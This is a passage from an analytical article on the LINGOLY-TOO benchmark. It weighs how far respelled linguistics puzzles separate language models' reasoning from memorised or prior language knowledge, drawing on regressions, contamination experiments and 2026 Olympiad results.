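Khouja and colleagues then tested whether the drop grows with the amount of text available in a language, using the number of speakers, on a logarithmic scale, as a stand-in. They ran a separate regression for each of the five difficulty levels, once for reasoning models and once for general-purpose models, and corrected for the number of tests. Languages with more speakers had larger drops at the two hardest levels, Advanced and Round 2 (p < 0.01 for both groups of models), but the link was not significant at the three easier levels.

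LINGOLY-TOO suggests that when a puzzle is too hard for a model to reason through, the model guesses, and does so better in languages it has seen more of. This fits the strong results on easy puzzles, where a capable model may not need to guess. But the two hardest levels contain most of the sub-questions, so a real link at the easier levels would have been harder to detect.

The regressions in the first version of the paper pooled all the levels but treated the two spellings separately, which makes them easier to interpret. Scores on the original puzzles rose with the number of speakers, both for closed models (coefficient 0.056, p < 0.01) and for open ones (0.021, p < 0.01). After respelling, there was no significant relationship for either closed models (0.002, p = 0.73) or open ones (−0.003, p = 0.26). If languages with many speakers simply had easier puzzles, the advantage should have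 survived the respelling.

However, the number of speakers is a rough measure of how much text in a language a model was trained on. Latin has almost no native speakers but a great deal of text, and some languages with millions of speakers have little written material online. Such errors would usually make a real link look weaker than it is.

### The robust score

GPT-5 had the highest robust score, 0.29, which is 0.19 below its average on the respelled puzzles. Reasoning models were more consistent than general-purpose ones, but every model scored lower on this measure. Khouja and colleagues conclude that the models' reasoning is brittle.

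This conclusion is doubtful because the lowest of several scores tends to fall below their average by chance alone. A model with a 75% chance of getting any sub-question right, whatever the spelling, will average 0.75 on questions with four sub-questions. If it answers each question six times and only the worst attempt counts, it will average about 0.47. The obfuscated score of 0.75 and robust score of 0.50 in the worked example are therefore roughly what chance would produce even if all six versions had the same spelling.

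The effect is stronger for questions with a single sub-question. A model that is right 90% of the time will get all six versions right only 53% of the time, and one that is right half the time will get all six right about 1.6% of the time.

The effect of luck on the real scores depends on how much the models' answers vary from run to run. The researchers set the temperature, which controls the randomness in a model's choice of words, to zero where possible. That reduces the variation but doesn't always remove it, and some models don't offer the setting. In the IOL-AI Challenge, two teams entered programs that differed only in blank space and scored 19.8 and 16.7 out of 100. Sánchez and colleagues attribute the difference to variation between runs. Khouja and colleagues also found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes reached different conclusions when it repeated an analysis within the same respelled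 version.

As a control, the researchers could give a model the same spelling six times, take its worst result on each question, and compare that with its worst result over six different spellings. Only the difference between the two would be due to the change of spelling. Khouja and colleagues report no such control. Without it, GPT-5's 0.29 is evidence that the model is unreliable, since a solver who has really found a rule should be able to apply it every time, but it isn't evidence that changing the spelling causes the errors.

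### Giving models the solution steps

In a final small experiment, the team tested how models performed when they did not have to find the method themselves. Team members wrote guidance based on the original versions of two puzzles, chosen for their short solutions, and gave it to four models along with the respelled versions. The models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet in thinking mode, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o3-mini on its high setting. All four improved, and their average score rose from 0.66 to 0.76.

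Khouja and colleagues take this as a sign that better intermediate steps help models with unfamiliar languages. Two puzzles are too few to show how much the steps help, and these two were unusually easy for the models, which averaged 0.66 on them without help. The paper also suggests that knowledge inflates scores less when models have guidance, but it gives no guided scores for the original spelling, so readers can't tell whether the gap between the two spellings narrowed. Even when given the steps, the models got about a quarter of the answers wrong, so some of their errors on these puzzles came from carrying out the steps rather than from failing to discover them.

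## What the drop shows about knowledge, memorisation and reasoning

Respelling a puzzle leaves its solution steps unchanged, so a model that follows those steps should do equally well on both versions. Models score lower on the respelled version, so Khouja and colleagues infer that the models must have reached some of their original answers in some other way.

This assumes that odd spelling doesn't hinder a solver who is reasoning. But in the team's trial, people who didn't know the languages scored about six points lower on the respelled puzzles, and Khouja and colleagues accept that exposure to a language may not explain all of the models' drop.

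"Another route" also covers very different cases. A model might know *dilsiz* outright, or it might recognise only the ending and work out the rest from the examples. In the second case it has reasoned, but with help from what it already knew. Respelling takes away both advantages, so the drop can't show how much of the original score a model earned without any reasoning. The team ran three other experiments that help answer this.

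### Questions without the examples

The researchers repeated LingOly's no-context test, in which models can only guess or use stored knowledge, with both the original and altered spellings. The table shows the results for two models, with 30 respelled versions of each puzzle.

| Type of answer | Share of answers | GPT-4o, original | GPT-4o, respelled | Llama 3.3 70B, original | Llama 3.3 70B, respelled |
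| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digit | 13.9% | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Single character | 14% | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Yes or no | 0.6% | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.49 |
| Other | 71.6% | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| All | 100% | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

Blind guessing should work equally well in either spelling. GPT-4o's six-point gap therefore suggests that it had stored something useful about the original puzzles or their languages. Most of the gap comes from the "other" answers, which are the hardest to guess. The yes-or-no results mean little, because only about six of the original sub-questions are of that type. o1-preview, a reasoning model, showed a similar gap, with about 7% right in the original spelling and less than 1% after respelling.

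GPT-4o correctly translated "A doctor went to Wales" as *Aeth meddyg i Gymru*. It could not have produced this by luck, because Welsh puts the verb first and changes *Cymru* (Wales) to *Gymru* after *i* (to).

With the examples included, GPT-4o's score fell by about 0.16 after respelling. If answers like the Welsh one account for 0.06 of that, they explain a little over a third of the drop. The share could be smaller, since GPT-4o may have solved some of the same questions by reasoning when they were respelled. It could also be larger, because seeing examples of a language may help a model recognise it and recall more. The comparison is rough because the 0.16 gives every puzzle equal weight, while the 0.06 appears to give every answer equal weight.

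The rest of GPT-4o's drop could come from partial knowledge, unfamiliar spelling or tokenisation, and this test can't separate these causes. All three models date from 2024, and a newer model that has learned more languages might answer many more questions outright.

### Unpublished puzzles from 2025

GPT-4o could have translated the Welsh sentence because it knows Welsh or because it had seen UKLO's answer key. The five unpublished puzzles from 2025 help separate these explanations, because the four models the team tested on them had finished training before the contest paper came out.

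| Model | Original | Respelled | Drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (thinking) | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4o | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| o3-mini (high) | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

Knowledge of the languages can explain why scores dropped on puzzles the models had never seen, but memorised answers can't. Respelling these puzzles cut GPT-4o's score by 44%, compared with about half on the main benchmark. If memorised answers had caused most of its drop on the main benchmark, its drop on the unseen puzzles should have been much smaller.

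This is very little data, though. Five puzzles have about 60 sub-questions at the benchmark's average of 12 per puzzle, so o3-mini's drop of 0.02 amounts to roughly one answer. Khouja and colleagues give no margins of error. They say the five puzzles were relatively hard, which leaves less room for scores to fall.

The average drop for the four models was 0.06, about the same as for people in the trial. The puzzles were different, so the match may be a coincidence, but it means unfamiliar spelling could explain these results as well as knowledge could. The experiment is better evidence against memorisation than for knowledge.

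### Training models on respelled puzzles

In an early preprint, Khouja and colleagues also tested what happens if respelled puzzles get into a model's training data, an experiment the ICLR paper omits. They trained two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, on 12,110 respelled questions and their answers, then measured how much exact-match scores rose on those questions and on held-out questions.

| Tested on | Gain, 1B model | Gain, 3B model |
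| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions used in training | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| The same questions in new respellings | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| New questions from the same puzzles and respellings | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| New questions from the same puzzles in new respellings | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| New puzzles | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The models had learned the answers to particular questions but almost nothing about solving puzzles. New questions were nearly as hard for them as before training, even when they had trained on both the puzzle and its spelling.

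The models improved so much on new respellings because many of the answers had stayed the same. Respelling changes an answer only if it is in Problemese, so English translations and numbers are unaffected. On new respellings, the models gained 0.60 and 0.61 where the answer had stayed the same, but only 0.06 and 0.17 where it had changed. Their overall gains were 0.32 and 0.38, so about half the answers must have stayed the same. A model can recognise a question with an unchanged answer from the English around it and repeat the answer it learned.

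Repeating old answers can't explain the larger model's gain of 0.17 on changed answers, since the old answers would have been wrong. Khouja and colleagues suggest that some learning carries over when a model sees many versions of a question. For example, the model may have learned which word on the sheet to copy.

UKLO's own answer keys create the same problem. A model that has memorised a key could reuse the key's English and numerical answers after respelling, which would raise the respelled score and make the drop look smaller. GPT-4o and o1-preview show little sign of this, since they got no more than about 2% of the respelled sub-questions right without the examples. The team did not report that check for GPT-5.

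### Access to the benchmark

The fine-tuning results matter because anyone can download LINGOLY-TOO, including the answers. Khouja and colleagues distribute it as a zip file on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. Its CC BY-NC-ND 4.0 licence lets people share the data with credit, but not use it commercially or distribute altered versions.

Users must also accept a policy that relies on trust. It asks them not to train language models on the data or repost the questions or answers as plain text, which programs that collect web pages for training could pick up.

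If the benchmark did leak, the team could easily produce new respellings, but that would only partly solve the problem, because the two Llama models trained directly on questions in the test's format kept just over half of their gain when the spelling changed. New puzzles would work much better. A real leak would probably have a weaker effect than this training did, since a large model might see the file once among trillions of words, or never.

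### The 2026 International Linguistics Olympiad

Results from August 2026 show how much the best models had improved. For the IOL-AI Challenge, Sánchez and colleagues used the five individual puzzles from that year's IOL, which no model could have seen. The puzzles were about Central Alaskan Yup'ik, Yélî Dnye, Iquito, Sakurabiat and Komnzo.

The jury marked five systems by the same criteria as the human contestants. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 79.5 out of 100, which would have placed it fourth among the 255 contestants. The lowest gold medal score was 70.0. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 60.5, enough for silver. The other three systems, all built on open models, scored 20.3 or less.

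Khouja and colleagues concluded that this kind of reasoning remained an open challenge for frontier models. By August 2026, that was no longer true of the best model, Opus, unless it was relying on knowledge of the five languages.

Sánchez and colleagues found little evidence that Opus did well on the puzzles because it already knew the languages. They found little text in these languages online, and two large web collections had less than a megabyte each for Yup'ik and Yélî Dnye. They also tested whether nine models could pick out real words of each language from four options. Opus got 52.5% right, where guessing would give 25%. GPT 5.6 Sol got 75.0% and Kimi K2.6 got 72.5%, yet both did much worse than Opus on the puzzles. Across the nine models, those that did better on this test and a similar one on facts about the languages tended to solve more of the puzzles (a correlation of 0.38).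 But nine models are too few to establish a link, and stronger models may be better at both.

Next, the researchers removed the languages' names and background information from the puzzles and retested seven models. The changes in their automatic scores ranged from −11.7 to +7.4 points, and none was statistically significant. However, the experiment could easily have missed an effect. Opus lost 3.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −15.2 to +10.0. That interval includes a drop as large as the 11 points GPT-5 lost on LINGOLY-TOO, although the two tests score answers differently.

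Yélî Dnye was the exception, with scores on that puzzle falling by an average of 5.8 points (95% interval −9.9 to −1.9) and six of the seven models doing worse. But the language's name is a clue to the puzzle, because *dnye* means "language" and one item involves *nkéli dnye*, "English language". Without the name, models had less evidence to reason from, so this drop doesn't show that they had been relying on outside knowledge.

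Outside knowledge may sometimes have distracted the models. In their written reasoning on this puzzle, some open models drew on Papuan and Austronesian languages, even though the sheet said that Yélî Dnye has no known relatives.

These results only partly conflict with LINGOLY-TOO. Sánchez and colleagues removed the names but left the words in their usual spelling, so a model that knew some Yup'ik could still read it. The languages were also so rare that models had little knowledge of them to lose, whereas the largest drops on LINGOLY-TOO were for Japanese, Finnish and Italian. Both sets of results make sense if models use their knowledge of a language when they have it and the best ones can now manage without it. Respelling the 2026 puzzles and giving them to Opus would be a more direct test.

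The jury's comments also suggest how the models reached their answers. On Yélî Dnye, Gemini first wrongly proposed that the names of objects came from colour words. It switched to the correct analysis only for an item that asked how the colour words were formed. No model identified a marker *-a-* in the Komnzo verbs, though some contestants did. The models had to explain each task separately, which may have encouraged inconsistency, but some of their correct answers clearly didn't come from a full understanding of the language.

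However, rules that people found difficult also tended to be difficult for models (a rank correlation of 0.57). That would be surprising if the models were mostly recalling answers, because there is no obvious reason why the rules that are hardest to work out should also be the hardest to remember.

### The dispute over benchmark scores

*Construct validity* is how well a test score reflects the ability it is supposed to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks with a team of 29 experts. Several members of the LINGOLY-TOO team worked on the review, so it isn't an independent view of their approach.

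About 78% of the benchmarks defined what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 16% of the benchmark papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. About 38% of the benchmarks drew on human exams or other existing material, so models are more likely to have seen the questions.

Bean and colleagues recommend writing new questions where possible. Where researchers adapt an old test, they should report scores on both versions, as Khouja and colleagues do. The review also advises testing background knowledge separately and adjusting for it. The no-context test partly does this, but it covers only three older models and doesn't detect partial knowledge.

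*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two statistical checks. Tests of the same ability should give similar results (convergent validity), and tests of different abilities should give different results (discriminant validity). LINGOLY-TOO has some evidence of discriminant validity, since scores on the original puzzles rose with a language's number of speakers but scores on the respelled ones did not. Khouja and colleagues don't report whether respelled scores match scores on other reasoning tests more closely than original scores do.

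Sceptics can point to larger drops on other kinds of puzzle. *Lexical Recall or Logical Reasoning* (Beyer and Reed, 2025) used the "Einstein" and "Zebra" puzzles, in which a solver works out from clues who lives in which house, what they drink and so on. Both puzzles and their solutions are widely available online. Beyer and Reed kept the logic but changed the words, for example replacing drinks with hobbies.

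GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were nearly perfect on the original Einstein puzzle. When all five categories changed, their accuracy fell close to the 20% expected from random placement. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, held up until more than two categories had changed. The new words were ordinary English, so neither strange spelling nor knowledge of a foreign language can explain these drops. Memorisation is a much more likely cause here than in LINGOLY-TOO. But most models did better when Beyer and Reed only reworded the Zebra clues more uniformly.

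Respelling also leaves some of a model's prior knowledge useful. *SynthWorlds* argues that paraphrasing and word substitution can't cleanly separate reasoning from knowledge. It instead builds two sets of documents with the same structure, one about the real world and one about an invented world where a model's factual knowledge is useless. LINGOLY-TOO has a similar paired design, but its respelled puzzles still use the grammar of real languages. A model trained on a lot of linguistics may already expect vowel harmony or know how kinship terms tend to work. An experienced Olympiad contestant has the same advantage, so it's debatable whether a test of reasoning should try to remove it.

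Sánchez and colleagues are more confident in linguistics puzzles as they stand, concluding that knowledge of the languages doesn't determine success and that the puzzles are a true test of reasoning. Their evidence supports this for new puzzles about very rare languages. Khouja and colleagues mainly criticise scores on published puzzles, some of them about languages with millions of speakers, so the two teams disagree less than their conclusions suggest.

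How much inflated scores matter also depends on what people use them for. For ranking models, inflation does no harm as long as it affects them all about equally. On LINGOLY-TOO's leaderboard, GPT-4o, o3-mini (low) and Phi-4 rank in the same order before and after respelling. But on the five unpublished UKLO puzzles, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied at 0.25 in the original spelling, while Claude 3.7 led 0.20 to 0.15 on the respelled versions, though with so few puzzles that difference could be chance.
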